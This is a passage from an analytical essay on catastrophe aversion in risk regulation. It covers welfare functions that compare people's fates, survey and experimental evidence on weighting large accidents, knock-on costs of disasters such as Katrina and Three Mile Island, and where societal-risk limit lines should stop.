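The utilitarian function adds up expected well-being and is indifferent between all four. The second function gives priority to people with poor prospects by taking the square root of each person's expected well-being before adding, and it penalises only Ann's certain death. The third takes the square root of each person's actual well-being in each outcome, and is again indifferent because it counts each person's fate separately. All three functions are catastrophe neutral. Rheinberger and Treich point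 out that the main economic models of climate change are neutral too, because they rest on a utilitarian function.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes a function that does compare people's fates. It scores each outcome by the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. If one of two people lives, the average of the square roots of their well-being levels, 1 and 0, is ½, and squaring it gives ¼, a quarter of the score when both live. The shared toss never leaves just one survivor, and it gets the highest score. Bommier and Zuber's function can favour either side, depending on a parameter. With the value used in the table, a second survivor adds half as much as the first, so the function favours arrangements that leave at least one person alive.

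Fleurbaey defends his approach by finding faults in the others. A function based only on people's prospects can rate a change as acceptable even when every possible outcome is bad. He imagines a change in the climate that will benefit either high or low latitudes and harm the other. Because nobody knows which will benefit, everyone's expected well-being may be as high as before, although the world is certain to become much more unequal. A function that gives priority to people who end up badly off is, in his view, too risk-averse when everyone is sure to share the same outcome. Society then resembles one person taking a risk, and Fleurbaey thinks it should accept the gambles that its members would accept. The square roots make the function more risk-averse than the members are.

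On a national scale, however, Fleurbaey's function gives practically the same result for industrial accidents as counting every death equally. If k people die in a population of n, the square-root version gives a score of (1 − k/n)². In a country of 17 million, an accident that kills 1,000 is only 0.003% less bad than 1,000 times the harm of a single death. If the regulator compares fates only within a village of 400, an accident that kills 300 is 37% less bad than 300 times the harm of a single death. The discount depends on the share of the group that dies, so no single value of γ can represent it.

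Comparing fates also means that the well-being of people unaffected by a decision can influence the result. The well-being of past generations is fixed, but under Fleurbaey's function it may alter which risks living people should take. Fleurbaey replies that this is reasonable, since many people think a generation should avoid the risk of ending up worse off than its ancestors. Rheinberger and Treich report that many scholars consider this influence a defect. Rheinberger and Treich also show that a planner who accepts catastrophes puts less effort into limiting the damage from a hazard than a utilitarian would.

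### Equal chances without joint deaths

Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, consider this a serious limitation, because hurricanes and large industrial accidents threaten many people at once. They return to the case in which Ann's risk is 1/2, Bob's is 1/4 and the chance that both die is 1 in 8. They show that equalising the risks at 3/8 can leave that chance at 1 in 8, cut it to zero or raise it to 3 in 8, and so can leave the spread of tolls unchanged, narrow it or widen it. Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, likewise find more scope to satisfy both kinds of fairness when life and death are the only outcomes.

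A regulator who looks only at death tolls cannot directly value giving people equal chances of survival. One person dies whether Ann is certain to be the victim or the victim is chosen by coin toss, so the regulator must treat the two cases as equally good. Keeney's regulator equalizes people's chances only as a side effect of accepting gambles on the number of deaths.

The remedy is to measure individual risk separately. In another example from Gajdos and colleagues, a hurricane may destroy one of two cities, each with half the population and a 2% chance of destruction. The government can remove the whole risk from one city or halve the risk to both. Either way, there is a 2% chance that half the population dies, so the F-N curve is the same. Halving both risks is fairer, because everyone then faces a 1% risk, instead of half the people facing 2% and the rest none. A limit on individual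 risk could reveal this difference. Regulators who already have such a limit do not need to lower γ to protect the people most at risk.

Fairness also does not always require equal chances. Bovens compares base-jumpers with cyclists who cross a weak bridge at rush hour. A few base-jumpers bear a high risk, but they chose it. He thinks it reasonable to spend the money on the bridge, although its collapse would kill many cyclists at once.

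### Losses that fairness leaves out

The scores for Ann and Bob assume that a survivor's life is worth 1 whatever happened to the other person. Schelling's example of a family shows why that is wrong, but correcting it does not always favour a shared fate. Suppose two parents must fly while their young child stays at home. As with the US president and vice president, taking separate planes makes it far less likely that both die but nearly doubles the chance that at least one does. Parents who think that losing both would be far more than twice as bad for the child as losing one should take separate planes. Rheinberger and Treich still think it reasonable for the president to fly with family.

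A large accident harms many survivors, including neighbours, employers and anyone else who relied on the dead. Fishburn and Sarin's *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk* (1991) treats the distribution of deaths across groups as a separate concern from the number of deaths. On this view, a society might prefer to spread deaths over several neighbourhoods rather than concentrate them in one, whereas Schelling would concentrate them within one family. If harm to survivors rises faster than the death toll, it could outweigh any gain in fairness from a shared fate.

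Equality after the event may also matter less when the worse outcome is death. Bovens compares foods that could poison everyone at once with foods that would poison a few people. He suggests that a policymaker may care most about the inequality between the victims and everyone else if the victims survive but face ruinous medical bills, but may care more about avoiding a disaster that kills everyone if the poisoning is fatal.

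### When nobody survives

If a shared fate is fairer for two people, it might seem fairer for all of humanity. Fleurbaey comes closest to addressing this case. He accepts that his function ranks a hazard that kills everyone or no one above independent risks with the same expected deaths. He thinks people favor the opposite ranking only because they worry that a catastrophe for one generation would threaten the existence of the next. He sets this worry aside because his population already includes every relevant person, including future generations where needed.

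But that population is fixed, whereas extinction would change who ever lives, so applying his ranking to extinction is a doubtful inference. If the square-root version covers only people now alive, a disaster that kills 90% of them removes 99% of the score, and killing the remaining 10% adds almost nothing to the loss. The function also gives a 50% chance that everyone dies a score of 0.5, higher than the 0.25 it gives the certain death of half of humanity. This is the lifeboat problem on a larger scale, except that the gamble also risks losing all the descendants that a surviving half of humanity could have.

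The bereavement argument extends to this case, since almost everyone who outlived half of humanity would be grieving. But it counts only the grief of people alive at the time. In *Equality for Prospective People*, Voorhoeve extends the concern for equality to people who might come into existence, and considers how good their prospects would be if they did. It seems to follow that extinction need not make those prospects unequal, because people who never exist do not have worse lives than anyone else, though he does not draw this conclusion about shared fates. A fairness rule of this kind could rate extinction as no less fair than survival, so the case against extinction would have to rest on the lives lost or prevented.

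## Whether people prefer many small accidents to one large one

Surveys and experiments mostly contradict the claim that the public wants extra weight on large accidents. Rheinberger and Treich collected 19 results published between 1981 and 2012. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed. Some of the 13 are weaker evidence than the count suggests, and only four of the 19 concern more than 1,000 deaths. The claim about public preference is older than most of these studies and originally rested on accident statistics.

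### Inferring preferences from accident statistics

In the 1970s nuclear engineers argued that society must be averse to catastrophes, because it seemed to accept everyday hazards but worried about rare disasters. Rheinberger and Treich trace the argument to a 1969 paper by the engineer Chauncey Starr. The argument assumes that accidents become rarer in a regular way as the death toll rises, and that this pattern reflects what society will tolerate. If accidents with 100 times as many deaths are 10,000 times rarer, people must think each one 10,000 times as bad, which would make γ equal to 2.

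How often an accident happens depends on what safety costs as well as on what people want. In a country where a bus crash killed ten people about once a year and a dam failure killed 1,000 about once in 10,000 years, the frequencies would fit γ = 2. But a government that counted every death equally could end up with the same frequencies if dams were cheap to strengthen and roads were expensive to make safer. To infer a preference, we would need to know how much the government had been willing to pay to prevent one more death in each kind of accident.

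People do not choose how often many kinds of disaster happen. Large earthquakes are rarer than small ones everywhere, whatever the local population thinks of catastrophes. Where regulators have limited the frequency of large accidents, the statistics partly reflect the regulators' preferences, so using them to justify the regulators' limits would be circular.

Accident statistics also mix two different dislikes. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, separates an aversion to many deaths from an aversion to dangers that people face collectively and cannot control. She compares three dangers to a group of 1,000 people, each with one expected death a year:

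- Each person has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, as people with high cholesterol might.
- There is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a 1 in 100 risk of death, for example after a release of radioactive material.
- There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single event kills all 1,000 people.

The standard deviation of the death toll is about 1 for the first danger, 3 for the second and 32 for the third. Someone averse to large tolls would therefore find the first the least bad, but someone who doesn't care about the size of the toll and wants people to have some control over their own risk might too. Linnerooth-Buyer notes that "private killers" such as heart disease and smoking pose risks at least 100 to 1,000 times as great as those of hurricanes, air crashes or nuclear accidents. If people tolerate deaths from smoking because smokers choose to smoke, their tolerance doesn't show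 how they would weigh one death against 1,000.

### Four ways of asking

Experimenters can avoid these problems by keeping expected deaths constant and varying only how they are spread across accidents. They have used four main designs. The last three columns of the table show how many of the 19 results fall into each group. The discrete choice example is invented, and the others paraphrase real questions.

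| Design | Example | Acceptance | Aversion | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | A disease threatens 600 people. Is it better that 400 die for certain, or that there is a 2 in 3 chance that all 600 die and a 1 in 3 chance that nobody does? | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Paired gamble | What chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident with ten? | 4 | 1 | 0 |
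| Ranking | Are 25 to 30 deaths in one underground railway accident worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents? | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Discrete choice | Is it better to have five road accidents a year that kill one person each, or one that kills five? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a standard gamble, respondents compare a known number of deaths with an uncertain one, while in a paired gamble both options are uncertain. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, and researchers use the choices to estimate the weight people give to the frequency of accidents and to their size.

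In 1983 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to choose between certain deaths and a gamble, varying the probabilities and the death toll, which ranged from 100 to 100,000. At least 70% chose the gamble in every version. A year later Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the small accidents, although reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

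The certain option in a standard gamble can bias the result. Choosing it means condemning people to die, and some respondents may refuse to do that however bad the gamble's worst outcome is. Abrahamsson and Johansson (2006), in *Risk Preferences Regarding Multiple Fatalities*, used a trade-off method that avoids certain deaths. It works roughly as follows, with invented numbers:

1. A coin toss decides the outcome of each of two options. Under the first, either nobody dies or 300 people die. Under the second, either x people die or 200 die. The respondent chooses the x that makes the options equally bad, say 70. Going from no deaths to 70 then adds as much harm as going from 200 to 300.
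2. The researcher replaces "nobody" with 70 deaths and asks for a new x. If the answer is 160, going from 70 deaths to 160 also adds as much harm as going from 200 to 300.
3. The first 70 deaths therefore add as much harm as the next 90. Each further death adds less harm than the one before, so γ is below 1. For someone with γ above 1, the steps would get shorter.

Both options have the same probabilities, so the answer does not depend on whether the respondent exaggerates small chances. Abrahamsson and Johansson questioned 87 people in Sweden who had studied or worked in risk and crisis management, using death tolls of up to 1,000. Most judged that each additional death added less harm than the one before.

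*Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) used the trade-off method and a discrete choice experiment, with accidents that could kill between one and 100 people. Neither lay people nor hazard experts preferred many small accidents to one large one with the same total deaths. In the discrete choice experiment, which concerned road accidents, the estimate of γ, the exponent on the number of deaths, was 0.84. This means that an accident with six deaths counts as much as 4.5 accidents with one death each.

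### Results that are not about large accidents

Some of the 19 results have little to do with accident size. One of the three that Rheinberger and Treich classify as showing aversion comes from a 1982 study by Hammerton and colleagues. They asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, or let each of the 100 run an independent 1% risk of death. One hundred respondents chose the sacrifice. The gamble they rejected has a 26% chance of killing two or more people, but only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing more than five, so they were avoiding very little risk of a catastrophe. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question a few years later, 42 of 53 respondents chose the gamble.

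Keller and Sarin also asked the same respondents about 100 islanders threatened by a disease, with too little serum to protect them all fully. A health officer could give everyone the same dose, leaving each islander with a 10% risk of death, or give all the serum to the 50 northerners, who would then face a 5% risk while the southerners faced 15%. On average, ten people would die either way. All but one of the respondents chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses spread the possible tolls more widely, but the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal doses, a difference too small to explain anyone's choice. The respondents almost always preferred the option they called fairer, so the result is evidence that people want equal chances.

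A 1997 study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, which is also counted as showing acceptance, examined how people value saving lives when many others remain in danger. It did not compare large accidents with small ones. If this study, both of Keller and Sarin's results, and the one from Hammerton and colleagues are excluded, ten of the remaining results show acceptance and two show aversion.

### London Underground and the railways

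The most detailed evidence about real safety budgets comes from British transport. After a fire killed 31 people at King's Cross Underground station in 1987, London Underground commissioned research on whether to spend more per death on preventing disasters. In early 1994 Jones-Lee and Loomes questioned 222 people in 30 discussion groups. Jones-Lee and Spackman report that 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% disagreed.

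Rheinberger and Treich say the 67% thought the separate accidents were worse, but that goes too far, because someone who disagreed might have thought the two equally bad. In another question, the researchers described two schemes that would cost the same and prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, one by preventing large accidents and the other by preventing small ones. This time people could answer that the two were equally good, and 31% did. Catastrophe acceptance was the most common view, with 46% choosing the small-accident scheme and 23% the large-accident scheme.

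Respondents who had a preference then said how many deaths the other scheme would have to prevent to be equally good. At first, the researchers averaged these ratios and found that people valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as highly as in a small one. They later decided that this average was misleading. If half of a group values large-accident deaths twice as highly as small-accident deaths and the other half does the reverse, the group is neutral overall, but the average of 2 and ½ is 1.25. The researchers now score each person's preferred option as 1 and the other as a fraction of it, average the scores for each option and take the ratio of the averages. This method gives 1 in the example and 0.79 in the Underground study. For an accident with 25 to 30 deaths, 0.79 corresponds to a γ of about 0.93.

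Some respondents doubted that money could do much to prevent large Underground accidents, because the causes of such accidents are unusual and hard to predict. If they ignored the stated number of deaths prevented, their answers partly reflect that doubt and not only their views about deaths.

Later rail studies gave similar results. In 1998 only 20% of a sample of 130 thought the possibility of large accidents was a valid reason to give rail safety priority over road safety. In a similar study of 150 people from the London commuter area after the Ladbroke Grove crash, the share rose only to 23%. In 2006 two surveys with nearly 3,000 respondents in total did find a premium for large accidents. People valued preventing a passenger's death in a large collision 1.18 times as highly as preventing one in a single-death accident, and a death in a large tunnel fire 1.11 times as highly. If the collision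 killed ten people, a ratio of 1.18 would correspond to a γ of about 1.07, whereas a γ of 2 would give a ratio of ten.

### Officials and citizens

French officials gave very different answers. In *Elicitation of Decision‐Makers' Preferences for Management of Major Hazards*, Hubert, Barny and Moatti (1991) surveyed 23 people in the Lyon area, including most of those who made decisions about industrial hazards there. They asked what chance of an accident with 100 deaths, or with 1,000, would be as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of an accident with ten. Someone who counts every death equally would answer 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, while someone with γ = 2 would answer 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Hubert and colleagues found the officials strongly averse to catastrophes and concluded that their answers supported giving large accidents extra weight.

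Responsibility may explain the difference. The Lyon officials would have had to answer for a disaster in their own area, and Rheinberger and Treich suggest that such people may consider constraints that other respondents ignore. An official who expects a public inquiry after one accident with 100 deaths, but not after 100 accidents with one death each, has a personal reason to prevent the large accident, even if it does no more harm than the small ones combined. Expertise does not seem to explain the difference, since the Swedish respondents with risk-management knowledge and Rheinberger's hazard experts were not averse.

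*Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions*, a Swedish study of traffic safety by Carlsson and colleagues, directly compared officials with the public. The public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each. Among public administrators, about 40% preferred to prevent large accidents, about 40% small ones, and the rest had no preference. Officials may therefore be more averse to large accidents than the public, but the Swedish officials were far less averse than those in Lyon.

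Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, suggest that the scale of accidents may matter more to people when they think about society as citizens than when they think about their own safety as users of a service. A passenger who cares only about surviving has no reason to mind how many others would die in the same crash. This doesn't show that the public is averse to large accidents, however, because the studies that Rheinberger and Treich collected asked respondents to decide for others, and most still found acceptance.

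### Nuclear power and the cause of the accident

The remaining evidence for aversion comes from a 2006 discrete choice experiment by Itaoka and colleagues in Japan. They asked people how much they would pay to reduce the risk of death from nuclear and fossil-fuel power. The nuclear options varied in the probability of a catastrophic accident and in the number of deaths it would cause, from 4,000 to 20,000. Respondents focused mainly on the number of deaths and much less on the probability.

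That pattern fits a γ above 1, but it also fits people who find small probabilities hard to use and ignore them. Nuclear accidents also frighten people for reasons other than their size, including the lack of individual control. Rheinberger found acceptance for road accidents, where drivers feel much more in control. Since the two experiments differed in both the hazard and the size of the accident, they cannot show which difference made the Japanese respondents averse. *Evaluating the Seriousness of Disasters* (2009), a study from Lund University, found that the number of deaths was especially important to most participants, but the cause of a disaster also affected how serious many people judged it to be.

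### Wording, numbness and hypothetical deaths

Preferences about accident size can reverse when the wording changes. The disease question in the table comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). When they described the outcomes as deaths, 78% of respondents chose the gamble, but 72% chose to save 200 people for certain when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. In 2001 James Druckman used a version that mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, and 43% chose the certain option.

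Fischhoff described outcomes as deaths because he considered that the natural wording, and F-N curves also present accidents this way. This wording probably accounts for some of the acceptance in standard gambles, since Druckman's respondents were much more evenly divided. But wording is unlikely to explain the Underground results. Jones-Lee and Loomes described their schemes in terms of deaths prevented. If the effect worked as it did in the disease question, this should have encouraged aversion, but twice as many people still preferred the small-accident scheme.

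People may also be unable to feel the difference between large numbers. According to Weber's law, the same increase in a stimulus is less noticeable when the stimulus is already strong. Similarly, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that saving a given number of lives seemed to matter less when more people were in danger, an effect they called "psychophysical numbing". Small risks are also hard to tell apart. In a 1982 British road safety survey with 1,103 usable questionnaires, over a third of the respondents who were willing to pay something offered the same amount for two risk reductions of different sizes.

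Numbing would make an accident with 1,000 deaths seem less than ten times as bad as one with 100. If that is why respondents favour preventing small accidents, a regulator has a reason not to follow their preference, because they might change their minds if they could grasp the larger number. But this would not establish that γ is above 1, since respondents who stopped underrating large accidents could just as well count every death equally.

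Another common error works in the opposite direction. In gambles for money, people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are. If they did the same with deaths, rare large accidents would seem worse than their expected deaths justify, and respondents would appear averse even with γ = 1. Most studies still find acceptance, so Rheinberger and Treich conclude that either people do not exaggerate small probabilities in choices about lives or, more likely, other psychological factors outweigh the effect.

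Every choice in these studies is hypothetical, and respondents usually do not have to consider what their preferred option would cost society. Some may also answer carelessly. In a 2007 internet survey for the rail industry, 240 of 1,098 people rated an injury that needed no hospital visit and healed within a week as worse than one that required a night in hospital and up to two weeks of recovery. Jones-Lee and Spackman now recommend face-to-face interviews.

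Experiments with real money give participants real incentives but replace deaths with small financial losses. Friedl and colleagues (2014) found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that struck them independently of others than against one that struck everyone together. They seemed to mind a loss less if others shared it, which fits catastrophe acceptance.

In another experiment, Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave six players €40 each and asked them to contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund did not reach €120, there was a 90% chance that all of them would lose whatever they had left. Each player was sure to keep €20 if everyone contributed €2 a round, but could expect only €4 on average if nobody contributed. Yet only half of the ten groups reached the target. The players could not communicate, and those in the groups that failed may have wanted to avoid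 the shared loss but not trusted the others to pay. Many more groups succeeded in later experiments that let players communicate, so the game is better evidence about cooperation than about attitudes to catastrophe.

### Tolls above 1,000

Most of the studies cover accidents that kill from a few people to several hundred, the range in which the slope of a limit line matters for chemical plants and railways. Within that range, a regulator cannot justify a slope of 2 by appealing to public preference, but distrust of calculated frequencies could still justify a steep line.

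Only four results involve more than 1,000 deaths, and they conflict. The Japanese respondents were averse to large accidents. Fischhoff's respondents accepted gambles with up to 100,000 deaths, but the alternative was certain death for some people. The study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues used tolls of 5,000 to 20,000 and mainly concerned numbing. Sunstein's 2007 survey used tolls of 2,000 to 200 million. Rheinberger and Treich class its result as acceptance, although Sunstein would give priority to preventing the largest loss.

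Extrapolating from small accidents would not fill this gap. With Rheinberger's estimate of 0.84 for γ, a disaster that killed a million people would be only as bad as about 110,000 accidents with one death each. But that estimate comes from people choosing between road accidents that kill a handful of people. They had no reason to consider whether hospitals would still function or whether a government could survive. Someone could consistently think that six deaths in one crash are slightly less bad than six separate deaths, and that losing a million people at once would be far worse than losing them one at a time.

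## Whether the harm to society rises faster than the death toll

A regulator could have good reason to give large accidents extra weight even if the public does not want it. An accident that kills 1,000 people and also closes an industry or empties a city may do more than 1,000 times the harm of an accident that kills one. Some accidents cause enormous knock-on harm, but the size of that harm often has little to do with the death toll, and even some of the costliest aftermaths are much smaller than an exponent of 2 implies.

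### Accidents as signals

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that no function of the number of deaths can measure an accident's harm to society. They regard an accident as a signal of future trouble, so one that does little direct harm may have immense consequences if it leads people to believe that later accidents will be more likely or more serious. Their objection applies both to counting every death equally and to squaring the death toll.

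Suppose two accidents kill ten people each. In one, a coach skids off an icy road. In the other, a new kind of battery storage facility explodes, nobody can explain why, and there are 200 more like it near people's homes. Any harm function based only on the number of deaths, N, gives both accidents the same score. But people learn nothing new about icy roads from the first, while the second may persuade a government to close the other 200 facilities.

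Conflict over a hazard causes harm of its own, and Griesmeyer and Okrent list anxiety, litigation, modifications to existing plants, misplaced investment and delays. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, also considers damage to institutions. According to its *Understanding and responding to societal concerns*, societal concerns arise from hazards that could have repercussions for Parliament or the government, or provoke a political response. Accidents with many deaths are only one such hazard, and HSE's other examples include the genetic modification of organisms.

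The 1984 survey in which most students preferred to prevent single-death accidents is weak support for the signal argument, because it measured preferences and not the damage that follows an accident. Rheinberger and Treich cite a 2013 study by Huang and colleagues that gives more direct evidence that an accident in one place changes how people see hazards elsewhere. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, people living near a nuclear plant in China thought their own plant much more dangerous and much less acceptable than before.

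Blame also affects which deaths people most want to prevent. In one of the British studies by Chilton and colleagues, respondents gave preventing rail deaths clear priority over preventing deaths in cars. The questions had described rail passengers as blameless and car drivers as mainly responsible for their own deaths. Using their statistical model, the researchers predicted that if other people were to blame for the car deaths, the value of preventing a rail death would fall to 1.16 times that of preventing a car death. This is evidence about people's priorities and does not show how much harm each accident does to society.

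The signal argument does not always favour preventing large accidents. Some of Rheinberger's respondents said afterwards that a government is responsible for a series of small accidents, but saw a rare large one as a matter of chance. For them, 100 separate accidents would be a stronger sign of a badly run system than one accident with 100 deaths.

How much of the reaction counts as harm is also debatable. The explosion does not make the other battery stores more dangerous. If they were already unsafe, closing them saves lives, which justifies some of the cost. If they were safe, the closures are a real loss, but they result from a mistake. A regulator who counts that loss in full may spend money on preventing public alarm when the same money could have saved more lives elsewhere.

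### Four disasters and what followed

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused no immediate deaths. Griesmeyer and Okrent write that some estimates of the public's total radiation dose were close to 5,000 man-rem. A nuclear trade body at the time treated $100 per man-rem as equivalent to $1 million per life saved, which implies one death for every 10,000 man-rem. At that rate, the expected number of eventual deaths from the accident is about 0.5.

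The economic damage was far larger. In 1980 the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, an industry body, estimated that delays, cancellations and reactors never ordered would add nearly $1 trillion to fuel bills by the end of the century. The Center was arguing against over-regulation, and its figure covers everything that held nuclear power back, not only the accident. But if the accident accounted for even 1% of the total, that would be about $10 billion, or the value of 10,000 lives at $1 million each. No exponent can turn half a death into that much harm, because raising ½ to a higher power makes it smaller.

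Other accidents have killed hundreds of people with far less effect on the industry. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. Airlines changed their radio phrases and crew training, but people kept flying. Air crashes do attract unusual attention. Zeckhauser's *Economics of Catastrophes* (1996) notes that a 1994 crash near Pittsburgh that killed 130 people counted as a catastrophe, while the roughly 1,000 road deaths that week did not. He describes a "catastrophe mentality" that leads people to overcount concentrated losses. On his view, the attention does not prove that the crash did more harm per death.

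Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed local recovery. The US census counted 484,674 people in New Orleans in 2000 and 343,829 in 2010, a fall of 29%. The 1,100 deaths that Jonkman and colleagues report would be about 0.2% of the 2000 population even if every victim had lived in the city. The population fell mainly because the flood made homes uninhabitable, and most of the $138 billion of damage would still have occurred if everyone had escaped in time.

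The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people and had some of the largest knock-on costs of any single event. In 2021 Brown University's Costs of War project put the cost to the United States of the wars that followed at about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans. The attacks led to war because they were deliberate, whereas an earthquake that killed as many people would not have done so. This case supports the signal argument better than it supports any exponent.

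The table compares these costs with the extra harm that γ = 2 implies, using Høj's value of 7 million Swiss francs per death and treating one franc as equal to one dollar.

| Event | Deaths | Extra harm if γ = 2 | Wider consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No immediate deaths | 0 | An unknown part of $1 trillion |
| Tenerife collision, 1977 | 583 | $2.4 trillion | New radio phrases and crew training |
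| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 1,100 | $8.5 trillion | $138 billion |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 3,000 | $63 trillion | $8 trillion |

The damage from Katrina was about a sixtieth of the implied figure, and the cost of the wars was about an eighth. For Three Mile Island, the implied figure is too low.

### From a cost to an exponent

If γ = 2, the extra harm from an accident that kills N people must be N − 1 times the value of the deaths themselves. For ten deaths, that is 630 million francs, which a serious accident at a chemical works might well cost in lost production and lawsuits. For 100 deaths, it is 69 billion, and for 1,000 it is Høj's figure of nearly 7 trillion. Squaring the death toll is therefore not absurd for small accidents, but the extra harm it implies soon exceeds any plausible loss.

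The calculation also works in reverse. If K is the knock-on cost and V is the value per death, the exponent that gives the right total is

γ = 1 + ln(1 + K/(NV)) / ln N

For Katrina, K is 18 times the value of the deaths, and γ is 1.42. If V is $1 million instead, γ rises to 1.69 for the same flood. The September 11 attacks give a γ of 1.74 with the original V, and γ cannot be calculated for Three Mile Island.

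These results depend on Høj's stated assumption that an accident with one death causes no knock-on harm. Without it, a single disaster is not enough to estimate the exponent. If every accident caused further damage worth 18 times the value of its deaths, total harm would be 19 times that value at every toll, and would still rise in proportion to N. Harm rises faster than the toll only if the multiple grows with the size of the accident.

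To test whether harm to society rises faster than the death toll, researchers would need to measure the total harm from many accidents and plot it against deaths on logarithmic axes, where the slope would be γ. In an early and much-discussed 1976 study, Joseph Ferreira and Louis Slesin instead drew conclusions about the social impact of large accidents from how often accidents of different sizes happened, which does not measure the harm each one caused.

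Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, were divided about such inferences, or changed their minds. *Use of risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, a report from the university's engineering school, took both accident statistics and surveys as signs that society is averse to large accidents. It converted the calculated risks of several technologies into social costs using a range of aversion factors. This helps readers see what each factor implies, but not choose between them. Griesmeyer and Okrent, of the same school, doubted that anyone could easily deduce society's preferences from hazard statistics. The level of a risk depends on the cost of safety, how many people know about the risk, and whether those who benefit from it have more political power than those in danger.

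### A power of N as a stand-in

Slovic and colleagues would replace the exponent with a model of what is likely to happen after each accident. Suppose an explosion at one battery store would kill two people, with a 30% chance that the government would then close the other 200 stores for a year, at a cost of 50 million francs each. The expected cost of closure is 3 billion francs. The two deaths count as 14 million francs if γ = 1 and 28 million if γ = 2, so almost all of the harm is left out with either exponent.

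Defenders of the exponent can reply that nobody knows the 30%. Public reactions are hard to predict, and an assessor who follows the chain of consequences far enough can reach almost any total. The Nuclear Safety Analysis Center's list of possible harms from over-regulation included "social chaos" and a greater chance of war. The death toll is already in the F-N curve, and two assessors who apply the same exponent to the same curve will get the same answer. Using the exponent also gives a company less room to assume that the public will stay calm.

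This defence is fair where deaths and other losses rise together. Deeper floods in one country may both drown more people and ruin more homes, so an exponent fitted to past floods could be a reasonable guide to the next flood there, though not to reactor accidents.

An exponent that fits well can still lead a regulator to choose the wrong safety measures. Suppose a flood would kill 1,000 people, and a better evacuation plan would halve the toll. With γ = 2, harm falls from 7 trillion francs to 1.75 trillion, so the plan appears worth 5.25 trillion. It saves 500 lives, worth 3.5 billion, but the water still destroys the same homes. A regulator using the exponent would overvalue evacuation and undervalue stronger flood defences for a town that everyone can leave in time.

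A smaller exponent limits the damage from such errors. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe a 1977 proposal by Okrent and Chris Whipple to tax the risk that remains after safety measures, with a "relatively modest penalty" for large accidents. Projects with very large but improbable hazards would each need a separate decision, based largely on how essential the project was. In 1980 the American reactor committee suggested an exponent of 1.2, which gives a modest penalty. For Katrina's death toll, it implies about 24 billion francs of extra harm. That is a sixth of the recorded damage, so 1.2 is too low for that disaster, though much closer than 2.

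### Counting the same harm twice

An exponent that represents knock-on harm should be smaller when an assessor also estimates that harm separately. Suppose an accident would kill 100 people, counted as 700 million francs, and do 2 billion francs of other damage, for a total of 2.7 billion. If the assessor also sets the exponent γ at 1.2, the deaths count as 1.76 billion and the total rises to 3.76 billion. The additional 1.06 billion is justified only if it represents harm missing from the 2 billion, such as lost trust in the regulator.

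The new British guideline for chemical sites counts environmental damage twice if its "aversion disproportion factor" is partly meant to reflect that damage, because companies also estimate it separately. Okrent and Whipple's proposal assessed hazards at a high level of confidence, say 90%, to allow for uncertainty. If its penalty for large accidents was also a margin for uncertain estimates, the proposal similarly counted uncertainty twice.

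Michael Spackman, who reviewed research on public concern for the study by Chilton and colleagues, thought that cost-benefit analysis could include some of these concerns but never all of them. An exponent on the number of deaths could therefore be justified, but only to cover concerns the assessor has not already costed, and the number of deaths alone does not show how much weight those concerns should add.

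Regulators can also limit how often alarming accidents happen without putting a value on the harm. In 1980 the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center proposed that accidents that damage a reactor's core should be expected no more than once every 30 years across the whole American fleet. For a fleet of 200 reactors, this means a limit of about 1 in 6,000 per reactor per year. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to be several decades apart, partly to spare people near the plants and partly to limit economic losses. It also proposed a separate cap on expected deaths of 0.1 a year for each 1,000 megawatts of capacity. Under such a pair of limits, a meltdown that kills nobody still counts toward the limit on accidents, and neither limit needs an exponent.

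## Whether limits should continue beyond thousands of deaths

Most societal risk limits stop tightening at about 1,000 deaths, for reasons that have more to do with measurement than with how much larger accidents matter. A regulator who counts every death equally could extend the British line to the whole human population and still get sensible results. But if harm rises with the square of the death toll, even a tiny chance of human extinction can outweigh dozens of certain deaths. Neither approach settles whether extinction would be worse than the deaths it involves, which is one reason proposed limits on its risk differ by a factor of trillions.

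### Why the lines stop

Few of the sites that regulators had in mind could kill more than a few thousand people. A chlorine store can only poison people within reach of its gas, and the Danish EPA found that sites which break a limit usually do so at much lower death tolls. Extending the limit line to higher death tolls would therefore rarely change a decision about such sites, but it would place no extra burden on them. This reason for ending the line does not apply to a hazard that could kill more people, such as a dam above a city.

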